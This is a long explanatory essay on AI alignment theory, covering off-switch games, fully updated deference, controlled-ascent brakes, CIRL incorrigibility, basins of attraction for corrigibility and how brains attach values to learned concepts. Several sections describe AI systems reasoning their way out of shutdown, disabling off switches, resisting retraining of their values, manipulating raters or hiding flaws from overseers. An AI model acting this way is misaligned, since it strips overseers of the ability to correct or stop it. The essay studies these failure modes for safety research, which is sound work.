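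Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. For most decisions, doubt about the description affects all the options equally, so it doesn't change which one the system chooses. But it counts against an option that would cut off the programmers, because the system would lose its means of improving the description.

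Yudkowsky doesn't think accepting correction is enough. In one of his imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It readily accepts correction, but only after it has converted the Midwest. So the system also has to learn to check before it acts, since waiting ten seconds does little harm if its plan was right.

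He also warns that designers can't create a hypothesis just by calling a number a probability. If the number goes up whenever a certain signal arrives, the system may pursue the signal. The arrangement is also circular at the start, because the system trusts the programmers on their own word. If it has independent grounds to distrust them, their assurances can't fully remove its doubt, since untrustworthy programmers would say the same things.

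### Which safeguards to add, and when

Yudkowsky tied each safeguard to the ability that makes it necessary. He recommended that commercial projects stay one step ahead of this schedule:

| Ability | Safeguard needed by then |
|---|---|
| The system can resist changes to its goals, or work out that its current goals give it a reason to | Goals held as hypotheses, and a belief that the programmers usually know the right goals |
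| Its decisions depend on why the programmers' judgments deserve trust | A model of what causes those judgments, so that it can spot mistakes in them |
| It can imagine discovering that nearly everything it was taught is unreliable | The ability to treat the design of its whole goal system as a possible mistake |
| It has real general intelligence | All of these, worked out in full and tested |

He also wanted any self-improving system, however primitive, to have a brake on its growth, which he called controlled ascent. A counter records each improvement the system makes to itself, and the programmers regularly confirm that they have looked at the results. If 1,000 improvements are normal for a day, the brake works like this:

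1. At 50,000 unreviewed improvements, the system stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
2. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.
3. At 51,050, separate code shuts it down if it hasn't done so itself.

The software checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast system could change a lot in an hour. Yudkowsky admitted that a simple count would miss a few very large improvements. A more advanced system might also mistake the brake for a bug and remove it, so he wanted the system to have its own reason for stopping. If it believes that growing without outside guidance may make it less Friendly, then waiting for the programmers serves its own goals.

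Developers today would have trouble counting improvements, since training changes billions of numbers slightly at each step. But the rule behind the counter is that a system shouldn't grow faster than people can review it, and developers could still apply that rule by limiting how much capability a system may gain between reviews.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out mathematically when uncertainty about its goal gives a system a reason to accept correction. In their model, a robot can take an action at once, bypassing human control, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know what the action is worth to them.

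A small example shows how the game works. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If the person always judges correctly, they allow every good action and stop every bad one, so waiting is worth 10p. That is 10(1 − p) more than acting is worth, and this difference is never negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational person, whatever it believes about the action's value. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. At p = 0.5 it gains 5 by waiting, and at p = 0.99 it gains only 0.1.

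Now suppose that the person judges correctly only 80% of the time. They allow 80% of good actions but also 20% of bad ones, so waiting is worth

10 × 0.8p − 10 × 0.2(1 − p) = 10(p − 0.2).

This equals the value of acting when p = 0.8. Above that, the robot does better by ignoring the person, and below p = 0.2 it does better by switching itself off. The same algebra works for a person of any accuracy above one half, so the robot waits only while the person's judgement is more reliable than its own. If the person is right 95% of the time, the robot stops deferring once p exceeds 0.95.

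This isn't always a fault. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π be the probability that the person allows the action, let π′ be how steeply π rises with the action's value, and let C be the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to wait is

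Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The first term is the benefit of the information the robot gets from the person's decision. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the decision tracks value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. When the robot is certain, σ² is zero and only the second term remains.

In their model, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With the curve they use, someone who is right 80% of the time about an action worth ±10 would be right 94% of the time at ±20 and 98.5% at ±30. This is plausible for simple choices, but probably not for a capable AI's plans, because the plans with the highest stakes may also be the hardest for people to understand.

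Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available, so it would probably be worse for a more capable system. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates the person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is not fully rational, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this.

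### Fully updated deference

The calculation uses a fixed p, but a system that learns will keep changing it. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and the person is right 80% of the time. If they approve of the action, p rises to 0.8. If a second person with the same accuracy independently approves, p rises to 0.94, and the feedback that taught the system has also removed its reason to wait for anyone's permission. If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, the second approval should raise p by less, and a system that treats the approvals as independent will stop deferring too soon.

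In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of new information is the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, develops this into a general objection in its entry *Problem of fully updated deference*. In its example, a system considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It begins to favour the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first must be wrong and gives each of the other two a 50% chance.

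Suppose the system's best compromise would score 40 out of 100 under either function, and people left to themselves would score 70 because they know which function is right. The system should let them shut it down. But it could instead avoid the shutdown, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then score 95 by pursuing it. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid the shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

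If designers made the system believe that it can't learn the answer by watching people, it would lose its reason for deferring to them, which was the belief that their behaviour reflects the right answer.

Yudkowsky described a similar limit in 2001. He called it the Bayesian Boundary, the point at which an AI understands its programmers so well that it learns nothing new from what they say. He hoped the AI would then follow the instructions they would have given for good reasons. Before that point, people could ask it to slow down, but a controlled ascent wouldn't work after it.

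This is a serious problem only if the system has learned the wrong values by then, because people can no longer rely on its uncertainty to let them correct it. Supporters of the uncertainty approach therefore need a learning process that reaches the right values from a realistic starting point. The set of starting points from which it does so is the basin of attraction, which belongs to the next step. Critics doubt that anyone can guarantee such a process, so they want corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction.

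### When the system's assumptions are wrong

The system's eventual beliefs depend on its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer gets the prior wrong by misspecifying the set of possible reward functions, which leaves the system with no incentive to shut down when told to.

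In the example above, suppose the system is 95% sure that a type of action is good, when only 30% of such actions are. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 7.5, so it acts. In reality, acting loses 4 on average, while waiting would gain 1. If the prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, the mistake is permanent, because no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

A system can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) has a joke about an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. Answering all its questions about colour would not make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

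*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the fair point in CIRL's defence that any method can fail if people implement it badly, but grants that some methods are more fragile than others. Fragility matters more for a shutdown button than for most components because the button is there for when every other assurance has failed, as Carey explains in a quote in MIRI's *New paper*. A button that works only if the designers got the prior and the reward function right will fail when people most need it. Carey suggests studying systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

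Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a more ambitious remedy. The system would accept that its whole method for learning from people might be wrong, in a way that it can't treat as one more probability to update. It would let the programmers watch and correct it, rather than work out what they would say and then ignore them. Nobody has turned this into a working formula. Arbital compares the system's position to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a traveller that whichever city they choose will be the wrong one. The system would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its own goal would be mistaken, except the conclusion that it should shut down.

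### Tests

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The off-switch game is a special case. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for such a game in a version of Minecraft. The person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each time either of them places or removes a block, they earn +1 if the change is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20.

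PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced assistants that barely helped. They didn't know the goal and lost points for most of the blocks they touched, so they learned to do very little. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

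With a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3%. Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

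The experiment shows that a system can hold a very complicated goal as a hypothesis and revise it when a person corrects it. It is weaker evidence that such a system would accept being stopped, since the assistant had no off switch to disable. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was roughly right, and the experiment doesn't address Carey's objection. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting.

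They suggest applying the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user. This could work for programming, where hidden tests can check the result, but nobody has a description of human values complete enough to give the judge.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied language models' attitudes to having their values changed. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, fitted a utility function to the choices, and reported that larger models were more opposed to such changes. But a model that has to choose will pick something even if it has no real preference, and the fitted function can make these picks look more meaningful than they are. A hypothetical choice also isn't the same as an attempt to resist,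 and Huang and colleagues found that the values models profess only loosely match even their hypothetical choices. The trend is a reason to test larger models more carefully, but it doesn't establish that they would obstruct a change.

However, researchers have observed a language model resisting retraining of its values. Developers can't yet rely on a model's uncertainty to make it accept changes, so they have to keep its goals revisable by controlling its parameters and retraining process. As with a scaffold goal, this works only while the system can't interfere and people can tell whether the change worked.

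## Teaching the system how to interpret feedback

People revise a system's goals through feedback, which the system has to interpret. It can't do this from behaviour alone. Someone who always orders fish instead of meat may prefer fish and choose well, or prefer meat and always choose badly. Both explanations fit every order the person has made, and they will fit the next one too. To learn anything from the orders, the system has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want.

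The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βV), where V is its value to the person and β measures how reliably they choose. With two options, A and B,

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (V(A) − V(B)).

This works well for occasional slips. But suppose 100 people sign up for a free trial, all intending to cancel, and 80 of them forget. From the 4 to 1 ratio, the system infers that paying is worth 1.39/β more to them than cancelling. That difference is positive for any positive β, so the system gets their preference backwards, and data from more customers makes it more confident in the wrong answer. This happens whenever most people make the same mistake.

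Ratings are also unreliable if the system can influence the people who give them. If it assumes that people can't be manipulated, it will conclude that they love any trick that earns a high rating. Designers can't just forbid manipulation, because the system has to know what counts as manipulation. If someone buys a holiday flat after six hours of sales talk, whether the seller persuaded or manipulated them depends partly on whether they would stand by the choice. This makes manipulation partly a question of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, including how other people should interpret them.

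Existing methods assume these difficulties away. Kosoy's agent needs an advisor who never makes an irreversible mistake. CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, can learn from irrational people, but only if someone specifies exactly how they are irrational and which events in the world count as their actions. For example, if the designers count every word of a text message as the sender's choice, the system learns preferences that reflect both the sender and the phone's autocorrect. A language model that imitates what people write about values has a different problem, because it copies their mistakes too. It might not endorse the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, since people wouldn't know to endorse them.

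### Steiner's sketch

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, sketched a method in 2022 in which people's own preferences gradually change how the system interprets them. He imagined a computer of unlimited power, so that he could ask what a good method would do before asking how to build one. It works like this:

1. The system builds a huge number of models of the world, from crude to very detailed, each with a guess about what a person values. In one crude model, Steiner is always either eating, taking the bus or dancing, and he likes dancing. The model predicts that today he will eat, catch the bus and then dance.
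2. It scores the models. The starting rules reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity. People also label some examples, so if Steiner labels a recording of himself dancing as good, every model in which he values what is happening there gains points.
3. It combines the models' values to rate plans. It might do this by translating each model's values into its own concepts and being cautious where the models disagree.
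4. It looks through the preferences it has inferred for any that concern the modelling itself, adjusts the scoring rules slightly to fit them, and starts again.

Steiner illustrates the last step with a smoker who wants other people to treat his craving as an addiction and not as what he truly wants. Suppose, with invented scores, that two models predict his behaviour equally well and get 9 points each. The model in which he simply wants cigarettes loses 2 points for complexity, and the model in which an addiction overrides his wish to quit loses 4, so the simpler model scores higher, 7 to 5. If the system then adjusts its rules by one point per round in favour of models that respect his request, the addiction model ties after two rounds and leads after three.

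Steiner calls several steps "miracles" because nobody knows how to carry them out. Nobody knows which preferences the system should treat as biases before it has learned anything about how people want it to interpret them. Another unsolved step is getting a higher-order preference out of a model of a person and turning it into a change in the scoring rules. Steiner also says he doesn't yet understand the options for combining the models' values. He thinks nobody could design a satisfactory value learner even with unlimited computing power.

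The choice of starting rules seems especially important because the loop could reinforce a bad one. If the rules give most weight to what the smoker says with a cigarette in his hand, the system may infer that he wants people to stop lecturing him. It would then adjust its rules to discount his plans to quit. Keeping each adjustment small gives people time to notice the mistake, but doesn't ensure that the adjustments improve the rules.

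One reader suggested that the AI could stop and talk to people about their values, and tried this with OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code. The reader listed some things they liked, then added watching a show before bed, but Codex left out the show until the reader complained. Steiner replied that the system might treat some text about people's preferences as authoritative, at least at first, but that he expected a lot of the feedback to come from tools for reading the system's internal states.

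### Feedback about feedback

Abram Demski's "learning normativity" approach assumes that people will make mistakes in every instruction they give, including instructions about how to learn, so the system has to accept feedback at every level. A user might mark an answer as bad, then say "ignore last night's ratings, I was tired", and later add "you believe my excuses too easily". The first comment is about how to interpret the ratings, and the second is about how to interpret comments like the first.

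In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that there is no perfect loss function, meaning the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and so no perfect feedback either. He wants three things from feedback:

- People can say how sure they are of it.
- The system can reinterpret old feedback when it learns more about people's biases.
- People can correct how the system reached an answer as well as the answer itself.

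The system can reinterpret old feedback only if it has stored it. Suppose the system assigns an answer a 50% chance of being bad, and then a user whose ratings are right 70% of the time marks it as bad late at night. The probability that it is bad rises to 70%. If the system later learns that this user's late-night ratings are no better than coin flips, the probability should go back to 50%. The system couldn't make that correction if it had stored only the 70%, without the rating and the time it was given.

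People can give feedback on only a few levels, so Demski thinks the system has to apply what it learns at one level to others. Otherwise it would stay very uncertain about how to learn, and could hardly learn anything else.

He proposed recursive quantilizers as a way to do this. They apply the quantilizer's rule to whole question-answering systems:

1. Draw two systems from the current collection.
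2. Ask one of them for a safe distribution over possible new systems.
3. Ask the other for a good way to score them.
4. Choose a new system at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the safe distribution.
5. Train a fast neural network to imitate the results of this process, much as in iterated amplification, and repeat.

If the systems have learned from people's feedback that tired users give poor ratings, the answers in steps 2 and 3 change, and so does the choice of the next system. The systems therefore get better at interpreting feedback as they improve in other ways.

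However, the safety guarantee is weaker than an ordinary quantilizer's because a system, rather than a person, now decides which distribution to trust. If the system always trusts the distribution from the previous round, the bounds on risk multiply. Even a mild q of 1/2 would allow 2^10, or 1,024, times the original risk after ten rounds. Demski also checked the design against his requirements and found that it didn't fully allow the system to reinterpret feedback.

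A reviewer doubted that people could give useful feedback at such abstract levels, since they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski replied that the system has to be able to use this feedback but doesn't depend on getting it. If feedback at some levels taught it not to manipulate people, it could apply that lesson at the others. The reviewer also worried that the first few pieces of feedback determine how the system interprets all later feedback, so an early mistake could teach it to ignore people altogether.

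The reviewer would rather choose one decent method of interpreting feedback, confine the system to approved situations, and revise both as the system grows. Demski thinks any fixed method will fail when a sufficiently powerful system applies it. The reviewer agrees about very powerful systems but thinks people can notice when a method stops working and replace it. This approach would fail if the system hid the problem from them.

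Language models provide some evidence for the reviewer's view. A training method based on a crude interpretation of feedback can still produce a model that interprets feedback well. Developers have trained models on people's comparisons under the Boltzmann assumption, and these models can usually tell what someone means by a loosely worded request. The number of levels may therefore matter less than whether the model has learned the right idea in the first place.

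### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong doubts that feedback can teach a system values unless the system already has fairly good ones. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, he responds to Rohin Shah's suggestion that a well-motivated AI could ask people what they prefer and, if their answer depended on the wording of the question, ask how they wanted it worded.

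Armstrong gives the example of a robot that asks "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually pointless, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. To ask well, a system has to know which questions matter, avoid steering the answers, and notice when someone's preferences are unclear. This is easier if it already knows what people value, so Armstrong concludes that human feedback works best on an AI that is already well aligned. A hostile AI would look for ways around the requirement to ask. An AI whose only goal was to satisfy the requirement might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who constantly gave it feedback.

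A commenter replied that a person, Alice, could help Bob in this way without knowing all his values. She could even help an alien, and though she would make mistakes, they probably wouldn't be catastrophic. Armstrong answered that Alice would need to understand how the alien's mind works, or she would just project human assumptions onto it. The commenter said Alice should learn this first and be very careful until she had.

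The commenter seems right about knowledge, at least for today's systems. Language models have learned enough about people from their training text to identify a trapped cat as something that matters, so they don't start with as little knowledge as Alice would have of an alien. But Alice already wants to help in the example, and Armstrong thinks that motivation is the difficult part. He suggests that other kinds of value learning might make an AI well-motivated enough to ask honest questions. It would learn more about human values from the answers and could then use feedback better. This bootstrapping would work only if a system that starts out slightly wrong becomes less wrong with each round.

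### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that an ordinary agent with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on to any successor it builds, because it wants the successor to share its own preferences. A corrigible agent instead wants the successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation, so it helps to produce one. The builders then only have to start within the "basin of attraction", which means close enough for repeated correction to remove the remaining errors.

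The argument claims that a corrigible system will notice and repair its own drift, and that a partly corrigible system will help people make it fully corrigible. Both claims depend on people still being able to reach the system. One commenter compared such a system to a space probe that receives new software by radio. Engineers can replace a clumsy program as long as the probe responds to their signals, but if they upload one that doesn't work, they lose the probe for good.

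In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley (2024) lists what an AI needs for this to work:

- It must be willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and stay willing after each change.
- It must steer the changes towards what people want, which means it already has to care about that.
- The changes must make progress overall, without taking it outside the basin on the way.

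Dearnaley then sets out 23 steps of reasoning that he thinks would persuade a capable and roughly well-meaning AI to keep improving its values. One step addresses the problem that a system will always reject a change to its goals if it judges the change by its current ones. He points out that the new goals would always favour the change, so neither verdict is informative. The AI should instead investigate which goals are closer to what its makers wanted.

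Dearnaley argues that the AI would care because a made object gets its purpose from its maker, as a beaver's dam does, so an AI's purpose is to do what its makers would want. A commenter objected that "purpose" can mean either the reason something exists or the goal it pursues, so an AI could understand that its makers had given it the wrong goal and conclude "too bad for them!" Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting an AI to act on its purpose. MIRI made much the same point to Davis, that an AI could understand morality without becoming moral. The 23 steps might guide an AI that already cares about what people want, but they don't give an AI a reason to start caring.

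Dearnaley places part of the basin's edge where an AI's self-interest balances its wish to serve its makers. An AI with less self-interest would accept that this trait is a flaw and let people remove it, while one with more would keep it. He thinks this danger is greater for language models because they learn from the writing of people, whom evolution made self-interested. After asking GPT-4 a few questions, he thought it was close to the basin but perhaps not inside it, though this was an informal impression of a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

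Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control it. Harms gives two reasons. Corrigibility is a much simpler idea than human values, so training is more likely to get near it. And people may be able to fix a near miss, because a mostly corrigible AI lets them correct it, while an AI with almost any other goal would protect that goal. A second goal, such as harmlessness, would give the AI something to protect. The drawback is that Harms's AI would build a bioweapon if the people in charge insisted after repeated warnings.

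### What has to hold

A simple formula shows what the basin argument needs. Let e be the system's error, meaning how far its values are from the intended ones, and suppose that each round of correction changes it as follows:

next error = a × present error + b.

Here, a is the share of the current error left after correction, and b is the new error each round adds. New error can come from mistaken feedback, the side effects of a fix, or new abilities that change how the old values work. Training may contribute too. According to Wilbin, who interviewed Harms, Harms thinks almost every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

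With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an initial error of 10 falls to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and approaches 2. A system that starts with no error also ends up near 2, because the error approaches b/(1 − a) when a is between zero and one. With a = 1.1 and the same b, an error of 10 grows to 12, then 14.2, reaches about 42 after ten rounds, and keeps growing without limit.

The formula has no basin with an edge, since every starting point ends up at 2 in the first case and none of them settles in the second. To get an edge, correction has to work less well when the error is larger, as one would expect if a badly misaligned system resists it. Suppose a = 0.4 + 0.05e and b is still 1. The error then stays constant when

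e = 0.4e + 0.05e² + 1,

which has the solutions 2 and 10. A system that starts with an error of 9 improves to 8.65 and eventually gets to 2, while one that starts at 11 gets worse with every round. The basin extends up to an error of 10.

If b rises above 1.8, the basin disappears, because the equation has no solution and the error grows from any starting point. So a capability step that adds too much new error per round could ruin a process that worked at every earlier step.

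The numbers here only illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real system, and there is no agreed way to measure *e*. Christiano's reasoning suggests that a corrigible system would keep *a* low, but it doesn't show that *a* stays below one or that *b* stays small as the system grows.

Harms himself has become more doubtful. He now thinks the image of a basin hides how different two almost equally corrigible systems can be inside. Turning one into the other might mean building an almost new mind, and such a large change could easily take the system out of the basin. He also found a serious mistake in the formula he had proposed for corrigibility. The formula subtracts a term for how well things go when people's actions match their values, as they normally do, so an AI that maximised the formula would gain by making the normal case terrible. Harms still considers corrigibility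 the most promising target, but he has dropped the formula and tells readers not to trust his mathematics.

### Errors that testing doesn't reveal

Jeremy Gillen persuaded Harms of the first of these problems. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen argues that people can correct only the errors they can detect, and that they will run out of detectable errors long before the system is safe. He compares the task to designing a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find there, but the customer needs the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builders also have to understand how those conditions will differ from the ones on the lake.

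For an AI, the storm comes after it has helped with many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Gillen gives several examples of flaws that might show up only then. In one, an AI behaves well by imagining an overseer's approval, but does this only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would stop doing this once it knew more than everyone.

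Extending the formula shows how misleading the tests might be. Suppose a system has a visible error of 10, which halves with each round of correction, and a hidden error of 3, which correction does not reduce. After five rounds, the visible error is about 0.3 and the testers can report that they have removed 97% of the problem, but the hidden error is still 3. Gillen thinks machine learning makes this worse, because developers can train away a bad behaviour without knowing whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

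Commenters asked why the AI couldn't report such problems as it began to notice them. One pointed out that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages, which gives a pastor time to intervene. Gillen granted that this sometimes works. But he expects a highly capable AI to change quickly once it examines a belief, and he doubts that developers would make more than a superficial fix in response to an ambiguous warning.

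Gillen concludes that the iterative path is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining many possible designs and estimating how each could go wrong, and he acknowledges that this search for flaws could make him overestimate the risk. His argument better supports the more modest conclusion that a falling number of detected faults is poor evidence that the system is safe. Developers would have better evidence if they could predict which faults an increase in capability would expose, and then found exactly those after making it.

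### When the overseer is wrong

Even perfect correction only moves a system towards what its overseer wants, and the overseer may want the wrong things. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* gives examples of people who overvalue a current ideology, refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs, or choose advisers who agree with them. The essay treats the overseer and the corrigible AI as a single agent whose values may be distorted. This pair can reach good values only if there is a basin of attraction around human values as well as one around corrigibility.

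If that second basin is narrow, a perfectly corrigible AI could help people make their mistakes permanent. One commenter worried that a series of changes, each of which seemed reasonable at the time, might end with everyone addicted to direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres and nobody objecting. If the basin is broad, a system that learns human values directly could also start out slightly wrong and still converge, and Christiano would have less reason to prefer corrigibility.

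Another commenter defended corrigibility, arguing that a value learner might lock in its best guess, while a corrigible system leaves people free to change their minds. The essay's author replied that some overseers don't want to change their minds, so their mistakes could become permanent anyway. With a value learner, people might at least examine the higher-order preferences it has inferred from them and see that they are unsafe.

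## Attaching values to concepts as the system learns them

Correction works best on a system that already cares about roughly the right thing, but a system that learns as it operates needs some motivation before it has learned concepts such as honesty. Most human adults care about being fair, though they were born without a concept of fairness. Several researchers have studied how brains attach motives to concepts learned during life, hoping to do something similar in an AI.

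### A large learning system and a small steering system

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience for its use in AI safety, divides the brain into two parts in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025). The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a world-model from experience. The steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of small circuits laid out by the genes. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth. These cells contain no concept of a restaurant, but the cortex learns that restaurants lead to the reward.

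Social motives are more puzzling. Suppose Rita makes a political remark that implies her listener is stupid, and the listener feels hurt. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit produces the hurt, because the wish to be liked appears very early in childhood and across cultures. But the listener's concepts of Rita, politics and implication were all learned during life, in cells whose roles the genes couldn't have specified. The circuit somehow has to respond to the right concepts. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

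Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, draws the strong conclusion from it in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genes can't contain a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death or about cheating on a partner. He compares the genes to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees and tries to write code, before training, that will count the trees in its world-model. The code can't work because nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form. Likewise, even a concept's rough location in the brain wouldn't be reliable, since people born blind have very differently arranged functional areas. The genes can only wire circuits to signals in predictable places, such as those from the eye, so they could build a crude detector for cute faces.

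One critic replied that the older control circuits evolved first and the cortex evolved with connections to them. The critic argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concept of a dangerous man with a weapon is connected to fear from the beginning. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. He put the chance that the genes have access to several interesting mental events at 3%.

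### Imprinting

Filial imprinting is a simple case in which an animal's motives become attached to something it has learned. Soon after hatching, a chick or gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object and follows it around. In nature the object is nearly always its mother, but goslings will also imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes sketches a way that a gosling's brain could do this, with a critical period from 13 to 16 hours after hatching:

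1. A simple image processor in the steering system looks for anything roughly mother-like.
2. When it finds something, it sends a training signal to a separate, learned detector, labelling whatever the gosling is now seeing as "mother".
3. The learned detector adjusts until it responds strongly to that particular object.
4. When the critical period ends, the training signals stop and the learned detector stays as it is.
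5. The steering system rewards the gosling for being near the object that the learned detector recognises, and for planning to get there.

The learned detector's output travels along a fixed line to the steering system, so the genes only need to specify where the line ends. Byrnes finds this account plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

Experiments on chicks support the first step. In *Interaction between acquired preferences and developing predispositions during imprinting*, Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1985) exposed some chicks to a rotating red box, some to a rotating stuffed jungle fowl and some only to light. Either 2 or 24 hours later, they let the chicks choose between the box and the fowl. At 2 hours, the chicks tended to prefer whatever they had been exposed to. By 24 hours, their preferences had shifted towards the fowl, even among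 chicks that had never seen one. The chicks were apparently learning about a particular object while an innate preference for hen-like things developed separately.

That innate preference is crude. Johnson and Horn (1988) found that it depended mainly on the head and neck, and that chicks didn't favour a stuffed hen over a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and made moving dots the first thing they saw. The chicks preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved in non-biological ways, but they also approached dots that moved like a cat. A detector this broad is good enough if the first animal a chick sees is usually its mother.

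*Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that artificial agents trained with reinforcement learning and curiosity developed imprinting spontaneously when they grew up together. So imprinting-like behaviour doesn't prove that an animal has a special circuit for it. But this result doesn't explain why a chick that has only seen a red box comes to prefer a hen. It is also unclear how far results from one kind of imprinting apply to others. In a review of the field's methods, Chamberlain and colleagues argue that researchers have studied the various kinds so differently that it is hard to tell whether they share a mechanism.

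### Cannell's proxy matching

Jacob Cannell thinks evolution used the same trick for much more than imprinting. He calls it correlation-guided proxy matching in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, the 2022 essay that proposed the simulated worlds described earlier. An innate circuit roughly approximates a concept that the cortex will learn later. The two tend to be active at the same time, and the brain can use this correlation to connect the innate circuit to the learned concept. Babies, for example, are born with a face detector that is little more than a smiley-face detector. As long as it responds more to real faces than to other things, the brain can use it to find the much better face detector that forms in the cortex.

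A good detector can learn from a bad one. Suppose a chick's mother appears in 200 of its first 1,000 views. The innate detector fires on 180 of these and on 40 of the other 800, so it makes 60 mistakes. A learned detector can tell the mother apart from other objects, but it needs the innate detector to label which one matters. Each view on which the innate detector fires gets the label, so 90% of the mother's views have it and only 5% of the others do. If the learned detector treats an object as the mother whenever most of its views have the label, it classifies all 1,000 views correctly.

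This works because the innate detector's mistakes are scattered. But if 100 of the other views show a red box that always sets off the detector, all of the box's views will have the label and the chick will become attached to the box too. More examples won't help, because they will contain the same mistake.

Cannell wants to use proxy matching to make an AI care about the other agents in its simulated world, whose wishes it has learned to predict. The AI would start out pursuing empowerment, which means keeping many options open, because this drives it to learn. Proxy matching would then find the part of its world-model that represents other agents' interests and gradually replace empowerment with those interests as the AI's goal. If the switch comes too early, the AI will understand others poorly, and if it comes too late, the AI will already be powerful and selfish.

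Designers first need a crude detector of other agents' interests. Cannell suggests copying the cues behind human empathy, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and pupil size. Alternatively, designers could transfer a learned circuit from one agent to another, which evolution had no way to do between brains. They would train an early agent, use interpretability tools to find the part that represents what others want, and build that part into the next agent.

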